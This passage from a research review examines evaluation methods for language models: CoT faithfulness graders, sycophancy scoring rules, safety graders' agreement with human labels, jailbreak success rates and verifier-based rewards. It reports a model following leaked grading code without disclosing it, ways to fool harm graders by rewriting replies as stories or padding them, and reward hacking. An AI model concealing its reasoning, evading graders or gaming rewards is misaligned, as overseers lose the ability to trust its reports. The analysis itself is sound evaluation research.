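| Qwen3.5-27B | 1st (98.9%) | 7th (68.3%) | 3rd (69.5%) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 12th (37.1%) | 12th (39.7%) | 12th (39.8%) |

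*Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, but its results support this only for a few models, such as Seed-1.6-Flash. The rank correlation between the two classifiers is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90 based on 12 models.

The last column shows that the ranking depends on how the hints are weighted as well as on the classifier. Each model followed a different mix of hints, and an overall rate gives more weight to the hints that worked most often. Giving each hint equal weight moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh to third and GPT-OSS-120B from second to fifth, with the same labels from Sonnet.

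The ranking of hints also changes with the classifier. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched almost the same traces, and the answers that followed them, for single keywords. By this measure sycophancy is the most openly acknowledged hint, with a keyword in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but by Sonnet's labels it is the second least acknowledged. Young accepts that the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

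Matching single keywords is also a much looser test than matching the 38 patterns. The keyword list for the consistency hint includes "consistent", so a chemistry trace containing the phrase "consistent with the data" would count as acknowledging an earlier answer. This weakens the study's main finding that 55.4% of cases have a keyword in the trace but none in the answer, because traces often run to thousands of words and give far more opportunity for accidental matches than short answers do.

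The gap between traces and answers is still probably real. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a model grader to look for misleading cues from medical questions in traces and final responses. They rejected keyword matching because a false medical claim uses the same vocabulary as sound reasoning about the same patient. Depending on the model and the type of cue, they found the cue in 81% to 98% of traces but only 7% to 90% of final responses.

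### Two graders, one transcript

Replacing the patterns with a model grader doesn't establish how often a model acknowledges hints. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, acknowledged hints 39% of the time. For the same model, Young reports 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the combined classifier. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference.

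Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post that cites Young's work. Redwood could not reproduce the 39% figure with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, gave a considerably lower rate than Opus 4.8 on the same transcripts, close to the original figure. The post concludes that nobody can tell which grader is right without human labels.

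One of its examples shows how hard the judgement can be. DeepSeek-R1 was asked to choose the next step for an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin, and the prompt included a hint in the form of what looked like leaked grading code that accepted only B. The trace argues at length for C but repeatedly returns to the question of why the code accepts B. At one point it settles on B because of the code, then goes back to C. The final response chooses B on legal grounds and never mentions the code. Opus 4.8 classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint, while Claude 3 Opus classified it as arguing against the hint. The trace contains sentences that support each label.

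The Redwood grader records separately whether a trace mentions a hint and whether it relies on it, so the researchers could check whether a finding held under both definitions of acknowledgement. Models acknowledged a hint more often when it pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one. The median gap across 30 models was about 34 points when a trace had to mention the hint and rely on it, and about 21 points when a mention was enough. Every model showed the gap under both definitions, which makes it better supported than any single acknowledgement rate.

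### What human labels can settle

Human readers seem able to judge mention reliably. Linzmayer and Elhadad had one person label a random sample of 100 items without seeing the grader's labels, and the person and the grader agreed with a kappa of 0.94. This strongly supports using their grader to detect mention, although labels from one annotator don't measure how well people agree with each other. The sample also doesn't test reliance, where Young's classifiers differ most.

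Agreement can be lower when people judge the reasoning itself. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, four people labelled 100 traces for five aspects of faithfulness. On one aspect, kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.53, and kappa between the model grader and the human majority was 0.52. When agreement between people is this low, the definition needs improving before anyone can use their labels to choose between classifiers.

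Human labels can settle how to classify a behaviour when the instructions are clear. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied a related behaviour by planting an error in a model's reasoning and classifying whether the model ignored it, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Their first classifier treated "wait" and "actually" as signs of correction, and sometimes mistook words in the planted text for the model's own correction. They then switched to a model grader and tried four versions of its instructions. Among the continuations that did not follow the error, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% across the four versions.

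Two people then independently labelled 500 continuations using written definitions and reached a kappa of 0.93. Labels produced with the four versions of the instructions matched their agreed labels in 20%, 49%, 63% and 84% of the cases that could be compared. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the versions disagreed, so the differences would be smaller on typical traces. Still, the comparison showed which version was best, and Jia and Mu had used a different one for their main results.

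Young's traces are public, so other researchers could have two people read a few hundred of the 883 disputed sycophancy traces in full and label them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses suitable labels with its own model grader: the trace doesn't mention the hint, mentions it without using it, or uses it as a reason for the answer. If most traces mention the professor without using the opinion, the definitions explain the gap. If many openly defer to the professor, Sonnet missed acknowledgements that its instructions told it to count.

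## Fixed answer formats in tests of truthfulness, values and sycophancy

The classifiers disagreed about whether a trace acknowledged a hint, but there was little doubt about which answer the model had chosen, because the questions were multiple choice. Many tests of truthfulness and values use fixed options for this reason. A program can score a choice of A, B, C or D by comparing one letter with a key. The harder problems are in the question, since the options may leave out what the model would otherwise have said, or their wording may reveal the right one.

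### Three scoring rules

The first rule uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The rule records the most likely option letter as the model's choice. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60, "I" 0.33, "A" 0.05 and "B" 0.02, the rule records A. If the evaluator then drops the other tokens and rescales the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1, A gets 0.05/0.07, or 71%, even though the model would begin its reply with A or B only 7% of the time.

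Studies of values still use this rule. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) looks for option letters among the 20 most likely first tokens. If it finds none, it gives every option the same probability, so a model that was very unlikely to answer with a letter appears evenly divided among the options.

The second rule extracts a letter from the written reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes one version, which takes the first character if it is a valid option letter and otherwise searches backwards from the last line for a letter standing alone. Applied literally, it would record A for "A common mistake is to choose B, but the answer is C."

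Under the third rule, the model answers freely instead of choosing from options, and a program or a second model compares the answer with a reference. If a second model makes the comparison, the scoring no longer follows a fixed rule.

### First tokens and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether a model's first-token choice matches what it writes. They put 414 survey questions about public issues to six open models from 2023, with the options in ten different orders. To identify the written choices, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies. It was 99% accurate on the test replies, compared with 55% for string matching.

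For the smallest Llama 2 model, the first-token choice differed from the written answer in up to 66% of cases. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, because the model declined to answer as many as half of the questions and the first-token rule often recorded an opinion anyway. A dummy example in the instructions could also skew the first-token choice. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the rule recorded C for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread much more evenly.

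Similar totals can hide these mismatches. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one Mistral model scored 52.0% when graded on its written answers and 51.2% when graded on first tokens, but the two methods disagreed on 15.1% of the questions.

These rates were measured on old models and are not estimates for current ones. The rule can't be used on many newer models. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, notes that several commercial and reasoning models don't provide the probabilities. When a model reasons before it answers, its first token is part of the reasoning and may reveal little about the final choice.

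### TruthfulQA's metrics

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to invite popular falsehoods, for example by asking what happens if you smash a mirror. They judged by hand whether each model's free-form answers were true, then tested how well automatic metrics reproduced their labels. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BLEURT, which estimates similarity in meaning, both label an answer true if it is closer to the true reference answers than to the false ones. GPT-judge is a small version of GPT-3 trained on human truth labels. The figures below are for answers from sources left out of its training.

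| Source of the answers | Everything labelled false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| The same, prompted to be less truthful | 87.5% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 42.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 86.8% |
| A human participant | 6.0% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone testing a truthful model. The participant's answers were 94% true, so most of ROUGE-1's errors must be true answers that it marked false. Its estimate of the participant's truthfulness would have been between 66% and 78%. Even GPT-judge was less accurate than labelling every answer true. For example, it wrongly rejected the answer that the ugly duckling in Andersen's tale grows up to be a swan. A metric that is accurate when most answers are false may therefore become less accurate as models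 improve.

Lin and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version. It uses the probability the model assigns to each complete reference answer, rather than to a letter, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability. If the true answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 and the false ones 0.04 and 0.02, the score is 0.04/0.10, or 40%. Larger models generally did worse in both versions, which is good evidence that human grading did not produce that trend.

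The two versions can still reward different behaviour. The free version counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gives that answer scores 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore report informativeness too. In the best GPT-3 result, 58% of answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative. A model that must choose between a true and a false statement cannot decline to answer.

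The options can also reveal the correct answer. In *TruthfulQA*'s original multiple-choice format, test-takers could often find the correct answer by picking the odd one out, so its creators released a version with only two options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the new version, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that a shortcut exists, though a model that sees the question may not use it.

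### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model sees only the question and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as the reference. They compared answer matching with other methods on difficult mathematics problems. The correct labels came from a fixed-rule scorer, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa.

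| Scoring method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model picks from the listed options | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Most probable option text, with no options shown | 0.07 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to the reference by a very small Qwen model | 0.97 |

About 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice were false positives, in which the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer on its own. On two tests with written answers, matching by recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The choice of method also changed several models' rankings.

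Answer matching has a narrower use in alignment evaluations. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in those two tests, because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. Many truthfulness questions would fail the same check. For example, the question of what happens if you smash a mirror has many true answers, and "I don't know" is truthful but doesn't match any of them. Questions about values usually have no correct answer to match.

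### Forced choices about values

In the Political Compass Test, people agree or disagree with 62 political statements, with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts that pressed language models to pick an option. Without such a prompt, the most compliant of ten models gave a usable answer only 76% of the time, and three of the four GPT models never gave one. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, the models argued both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only 6.

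Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Scoring errors can't explain these switches, because the model grader matched human labels on 199 of 200 replies.

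The one-way change suggests that the models may have generally tended to agree when offered options. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds free-text questions to its survey of political bias partly because of this risk. Röttger and colleagues report that the models became more right-leaning and libertarian in free text, but some of that shift could come from which statements are worded in a left-leaning or authoritarian way. Writing a blog post is also a different task from answering a survey, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the options.

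Newer models show a smaller format bias on at least one kind of question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven recent models short stories about everyday moral choices and asked either "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?". A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of these. If it answers yes to each 40% of the time, it has a bias of 20 percentage points towards "no". Before any pushback, the bias was at most 6.6 points in either direction. After a simulated user disagreed with the model, the bias moved towards "no" by as much as 26 points in one model, so a researcher who used only one of the two questions could mistake part of this shift for a change of moral opinion.

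### When a changed answer is not sycophancy

Many sycophancy tests let a model answer, have the user object, and ask again. The simplest scoring rule counts every changed answer as giving in to the user. Suppose a model says that a shop opens at 10 on Sundays, when it now opens at 9. If the user objects and the model corrects its answer to 9, this rule counts the correction as sycophancy.

| User's objection | Model's next answer | Answer-change rule | What happened |
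|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't think so. Are you sure?" | 9 | Sycophantic | It gave way without a reason |
| "I'm outside, and the sign says 9." | 9 | Sycophantic | It accepted good evidence |
| "I'm outside, and the sign says 9." | 10 | Not sycophantic | It ignored good evidence |

A rule that counts every changed answer as sycophancy also counts corrections, and this affects published figures. SycEval, a 2025 test of mathematical and medical questions, reported sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but *PARROT* (2025) notes that most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but counts only changes from right to wrong.

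Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated SycEval on 400 questions with OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Luna. The rule flagged 40 replies, using Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of which answers were correct. Their own grader, which reads the whole exchange, cleared 20 of them. They read these 20 by hand and found 9 valid corrections and 11 replies in which Luna had kept its correct answer but Gemini had marked the new wording wrong. They describe the other 20 as cases where Luna abandoned a correct answer. This is inconsistent with their counts, because Gemini labelled only 19 changes as right to wrong and 11 of those labels were mistakes. If Gemini's other labels are correct, Luna abandoned a correct answer in at most 8 of the 40 flagged replies.

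They also applied the rule from another test, SYCON Bench, to 55 conversations in which the user supplies valid new evidence. The rule counted a change of side in 25. Their grader found nothing wrong with 14 of these and failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the change. The rule would penalise a model for handling such conversations well, although SYCON Bench was not designed for them.

Counting only changes from right to wrong excludes valid corrections, but it requires a known correct answer and can be unfair to the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that evaluators should judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time. If the sign outside the shop were out of date, a model that relied on it would have a good reason to change a right answer to a wrong one.

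A low rate of changed answers may also mean a model rejects suggestions even when they are correct. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus was also rejecting useful corrections.

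Developers who train against the simple rule could make this worse. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models to resist unsupported objections. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B then abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given evidence. They recommend measuring separately how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure alone and how often it corrects a wrong one when given evidence.

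Huang and Zhang add a control in which the model answers again without any objection, because Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes changed its answer just from having to answer twice. In their arithmetic tests, when a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, often after redoing the calculation, while Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, usually without showing any new work.

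### The case for fixed formats

Fixed formats make results easy to compare because every model faces the same options and answer key. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test for this reason, but limits its conclusions to where models fall on the test. This use is reasonable as long as the prompts are also identical. Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in wording moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

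Fixed formats can also save computing time. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that free-text answers from larger models, especially reasoning models, took orders of magnitude more computing time than reading token probabilities or restricting the output to the options. The saving disappears if the model may write at length before choosing. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

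The strongest argument for fixed answer formats is that a letter key doesn't depend on a second model's judgement. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran SycEval with its original grader, GPT-4o, the rule flagged 93 replies. The number fell to 40 when they replaced GPT-4o with Gemini, although Luna's answers were the same. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, since a model that does well only on answer matching may be exploiting the model that grades it.

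### From test answers to ordinary use

These comparisons can show that a scoring rule misreads an answer or that a format changes it, but not how often a model misleads or flatters people in ordinary use, where users rarely give it a set of options to choose from. Lin and colleagues did not take their questions from real conversations, and they warn that a model that does well on them may be less truthful in a specialised field. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had not tested whether people perceive the models' replies as sycophantic.

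The mix of questions alone can greatly change the result. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict more often when a user disagreed fairly confidently, by 25.5 percentage points on average. The increase was 17.5 points on stories where its earlier verdicts had all agreed, but 92 points on the ten stories where they had been most divided. If half of users' questions were like the first group and half like the second, the average would be about 55 points. An evaluator would need a sample of real conversations to know the right proportions.

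## How well model graders match human labels

Researchers who stop using keyword lists usually replace them with a model grader. Published comparisons of these graders with human labels vary widely in their results. In some, the grader matches people about as well as people match each other, while in one, several graders did barely better than chance. Much of the difference comes from which replies people labelled and what question they answered about them.

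### Validations with high agreement

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested whether models become less safe when they receive documents along with a question. They asked five models harmful questions whose answers are on Wikipedia, and had Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether each reply conveyed the specific content of a reference answer. Two people labelled 100 of the replies. Claude agreed with them 96% and 95% of the time (kappas of 0.92 and 0.90), nearly as closely as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.94).

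This task is a form of answer matching, which is easier than judging harm because the grader only has to compare two texts. Agreement was lower when a Claude model had to say why a reply was a refusal. The two human labellers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86, but with Claude at only 0.71 and 0.73. In almost all the disputed cases, they thought the reply wasn't a refusal. The model being graded had apologised for lacking documents and then answered the question. Claude's instructions listed reasons for refusing but didn't include an option for "not a refusal".

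For harmfulness itself, Indira Saravanan and Fraser report no human labels. They used the majority vote of three trained classifiers, whose pairwise kappas were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. The classifiers flagged similar shares of replies overall, but very different shares on some topics.

| Share of replies flagged as unsafe | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
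| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of these obviously covers fraud, so the majority vote on fraud almost always depends on whether the other two classifiers agree. The kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 shows that Claude can tell whether a reply contains a known answer, but it is not evidence about these harmfulness labels.

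Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, did compare graders with people on safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 scored reasoning traces and final answers from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as child safety and legal compliance. Three people scored 80 of these texts in the same way. With scores of 4 and 5 counted as unsafe, the average kappas were:

| | Grader and person | Two people |
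|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Final answers | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On this evidence, replacing one of the people with one of the graders would not have lowered agreement. However, the kappas pool all twenty principles, so the 1,600 scores come from only 80 texts. Many of the scores are also easy. For example, a reply about picking locks is clearly unrelated to medical misinformation. Agreement on these easy scores can raise the pooled kappa.

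The study's counts of unsafe texts also depend on a label that the kappas don't test. Li and colleagues count a text as unsafe if any of its twenty scores, one per principle, reaches 4. If a grader wrongly gave harmless texts a score of 4 or more only 1% of the time on each principle, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of them.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) has a similar mismatch, because it uses one cutoff for unsafe replies when checking its grader and another when reporting attack success. Native speakers scored 100 replies in each of four Indian languages on the same five-point scale as the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the researchers reduced the scores to "safe" and "unsafe", kappa ranged from 0.81 in Marathi to 1.00 in Punjabi. They counted a score of 3 as unsafe in this check, but their attack success rate counts only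 4 and 5.

The choice of cut-off greatly changes the attack success rate for some models. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered Punjabi prompts that led up gradually to a harmful request, Gemini gave 59% of the replies a 4 or 5 and another 29% a 3. The attack success rate is 59% with the cut-off of 4 that Mondal and colleagues used for their results, and would be 88% with the cut-off of 3 that they validated.

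### Error rates from a published table

Kappa doesn't show whether a grader overstates or understates harm, but the table of grader verdicts against human labels does. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept spoken requests. Its grader was a small language model trained on human judgements of refusals. People labelled 500 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.81.

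| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| People: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

The grader flagged 183 of the 186 replies that humans had labeled unsafe (98.4% sensitivity). It passed 271 of the 314 safe replies (86.3% specificity) and wrongly flagged the other 13.7%. Of the 226 replies it flagged, 183 were unsafe (81% precision). Its miss rate was 3 in 186, or 1.6%, rather than the 3 in 500 that Lin and colleagues report, because a grader can only miss replies that are unsafe. The grader labeled 45% of all replies unsafe, while humans labeled 37% unsafe.

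All 43 false positives were replies in which the model clearly refused and then explained the danger, gave advice on prevention or suggested a legal alternative. The topic seems to have caused the errors. A phrase list that matched the opening refusal would have scored these replies correctly, so replacing it with this grader would have added errors here.

The grader's 13.7% false positive rate depends on the mix of replies it was measured on. Lin and colleagues also used the grader on replies to 520 widely used harmful requests. For one model with their safety method switched on, it flagged only 3 of the 520 replies (0.58%), so it made at most three false positives, and a rate of 13.7% would be more than twenty times too high. Those replies were probably mostly plain refusals, without the explanations that trigger false positives.

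Lin and colleagues argue that the grader's errors make them understate the benefit of their safety method. This would follow if the grader made errors at the same rate with and without the method. But their table combines both conditions, so it doesn't show whether the rates match, and a method that makes a model refuse and then explain itself could well change the error rate.

Other graders produce more false negatives than false positives. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to three leading models. Two experts checked 270 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on the replies and found 10 false positives and 26 false negatives. Said and Sani report these as a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but both figures are shares of all 270 replies. The counts and the reported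 precision of 94.4% imply about 195 unsafe replies and 75 safe ones. Gemini therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, more than three times the published false positive rate.

Said and Sani also suspect that Gemini was lenient towards a related model. In a separate sample of 150 verdicts, Gemini rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both graders rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies safe. If the sample contained 50 replies from each model, as these percentages suggest, the gap for Gemini 3 Pro is four replies. Said and Sani don't report human labels for this sample, so it is possible that GPT-4o was too strict instead.

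### A test on replies that another grader had flagged

Harmful requests often produce plain refusals, which are easy to grade and can make a grader look good. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) removed most of these easy cases. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four attack methods. One attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and may try up to 10,000 times, which produced too many replies to label by hand. The researchers therefore ran a trained version of the StrongREJECT grader over the replies and had people label only those it flagged as harmful.

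People rated 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful. They rated 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, although the paper prints these percentages the wrong way round. StrongREJECT's flags therefore had a precision of about 22% on this material, whereas its developers had found close agreement with human ratings in their own tests.

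The labellers judged whether the model had complied, regardless of whether its content was accurate, so a reply with malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. Requiring accurate content would have lowered the 22% precision further, so a strict definition of harm does not explain the poor result. Paid workers supplied 4,272 of the labels. The researchers reviewed 90 of these and agreed with 95% of them, which is reassuring, but the review covered only about 2% of the workers' labels.

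The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset of 2,746 flagged replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the graders had accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. HarmBench's classifier had an accuracy as low as 45% on one model's replies to direct requests.

These figures cover only some of the replies. If an attack produces 1,000 replies, 900 might be plain refusals that every grader recognises and 100 might be replies that StrongREJECT flags. A second grader that guesses at random on those 100 would label about 950 of the 1,000 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A study that labels only the flagged replies would put the same grader's accuracy at about 50%.

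The design also pushes accuracy towards 50%. A grader that agreed with StrongREJECT about every reply would flag the whole balanced subset and be right about half of it, no matter how well both graders did on ordinary replies. Accuracy on this subset is therefore a poor measure of a grader's general quality.

A fairer test is whether a grader scores the harmful replies in the flagged set higher than the harmless ones. The researchers report this for JailJudge, one of the four graders, on Llama 3.1 8B's replies. Depending on the attack, JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. It therefore did little to separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes, and changing the cut-off would not fix that.

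The result is most relevant to attack success rates, because flagged replies are the ones that count as successes. It gives little information about missed harm, since people labelled none of the replies that StrongREJECT passed. The four graders date from 2024, and newer general-purpose models may do better on the same replies.

### When graders agree and are wrong

Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement among its four graders with a score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a vote is split. If p is the share of graders that call a reply harmful, the score is:

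S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1, but the graders consistently disagreed with the human labels.

For three of the graders, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on replies that all the other graders got wrong. If the graders' errors had been unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A majority vote would keep most of these shared errors, and an evaluator who saw four matching verdicts might be less likely to check them.

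One proposed remedy is to keep just the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate, but this raises average accuracy on the flagged replies to only 70%. Dropping the other requests also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model may be especially unsafe on requests that are hard to grade.

### Why more attempts produce more grader errors

Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of the replies to a request. This gives the grader a new chance to make a mistake with every attempt. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in N harmless replies is:

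1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Even an excellent grader fails this test when N is large. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time to each of 50 requests and never to another 50. The grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand.

| Replies per request | Requests with a harmful reply | Requests with a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 55% |
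| 1,000 | 50% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100% |

The reported rate is nearly right with one reply per request, but with 10,000 the attack appears to succeed on every request, including the 50 that the model always handles safely. The grader is just as accurate on individual replies, but the search continues until it finds one that the grader gets wrong. A keyword rule has the same weakness, since any of the thousands of replies could be a harmless one that matches the rule.

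In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision for that attack. This adjustment is rough because it removes false positives without adding the harmful responses the grader missed, but the reversal shows how much of an attack's apparent strength can come from the grader's errors.

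Some attacks use a grader's score to decide what to try next. This could make the problem worse, because the search may move towards text that the grader scores highly, whether or not the text is harmful. Human ratings of harm showed no clear rise over the course of the tracked attacks.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being correct, five flagged replies have a 71% chance of including at least one that is harmful, and ten have a 92% chance. But the flags on one request are unlikely to be independent. If the model never complies with a request, all of its flagged replies are errors, and collecting more will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

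Having a person read the flagged replies is a better safeguard and need not take long. In the example with 1,000 attempts per request, a person would have to read one flagged reply for each of 82 requests, out of 100,000 replies, to expose the about 32 false successes.

### Sensitivity to style

A grader's verdict may also change when only the style of a reply changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the replies in every style, so the rewriting had hardly changed whether people judged the replies harmful. The graders did worst on the story versions.

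| Grader | Harmful replies missed: original | Story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

HarmBench's classifier would label 55% of the original replies harmful, but only 39% of the stories. A developer could therefore lower a model's measured harmfulness by training it to write in a more literary style. Llama Guard's errors changed in the opposite direction, so the choice of grader could decide which of two models with different styles looks safer. Each percentage in the table is based on only 50 replies, so WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% is a change from 1 miss to 6. HarmBench's rise, from 6 misses to 18, is more convincing.

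All four graders became very slightly more accurate on lists. Formal news style doubled HarmBench's miss rate to 24% and hardly affected the others. These results give no simple rule about which styles are safe to compare, so an evaluator would need to test the grader on the styles the models use.

Eiras and colleagues also tried to mislead the graders by adding harmless text to the replies. WildGuard, the most accurate grader on the original replies, then missed every harmful one. HarmBench's miss rate rose to 94% when the added text was long enough. The added text doesn't always help an attacker, since ShieldGemma's miss rate fell from 50% to 28% in one version of the test. A rule that searched the whole reply for a specific string would still find it, however much harmless text was added.

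These graders are all classifiers trained for safety, so the larger models used in recent validations may not share their sensitivity to style. Those validations don't rule it out, because they tested only replies in the styles that the models writing them happened to use. Any of the validations could be extended with little extra work by having a model rewrite a sample of the replies and a person check the meaning.

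### Graders as training rewards

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader (often called a verifier) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader's mistakes affect what the model learns, and false positives and false negatives harm training in different ways.

If the answer to a mathematics problem is 1/2 and the model writes "50%", an exact-match rule may give it no reward. The model loses a useful signal and may learn to write its answers in the expected form. If the grader rewards a wrong answer, the model learns to produce more like it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a model raising the reward it is trained on while doing worse at the true objective.

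*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rules with model graders as verifiers in mathematical reasoning. It finds that rules often reject correct answers, especially as the model being trained becomes stronger. Model graders are more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but they are easier to exploit during training, so the reward can rise without a matching improvement in the model.

A simplified example shows how the more accurate grader can be the worse reward. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct, 69% have ordinary errors that the grader always rejects, and 1% have errors that it always accepts. The grader accepts 95% of the correct answers, so it is right 97.5% of the time overall. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by the share that the grader accepts, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

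| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers that fool the grader | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| 50 | 70% | 30% | 97% |
| 100 | 15% | 85% | 99% |

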